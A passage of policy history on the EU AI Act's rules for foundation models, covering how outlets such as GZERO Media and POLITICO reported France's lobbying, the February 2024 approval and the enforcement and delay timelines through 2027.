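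GZERO Media later wrote that France had tried "unsuccessfully" to water down the law. That understates the concessions, but it is closer to the outcome than Corporate Europe Observatory's claim, made before the deal, that the act had "no teeth left". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29* also noted that negotiators reached agreement even though some start-ups had lobbied against regulating foundation models.

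The dispute had not quite ended in December. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) recalls that uncertainty lasted until the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. By then POLITICO had moved on to another part of the deal. A 16 January report, "EU set to allow draconian use of facial recognition tech, say lawmakers", is credited to Volpicelli in the notes to *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024). Its headline again emphasised lawmakers' alarm.

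The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*. POLITICO's Pieter Haeck reported in the spring of 2026 that talks on delaying the high-risk rules had failed over machinery and medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Under the provisional agreement that followed on 7 May, most of those rules would start in December 2027.
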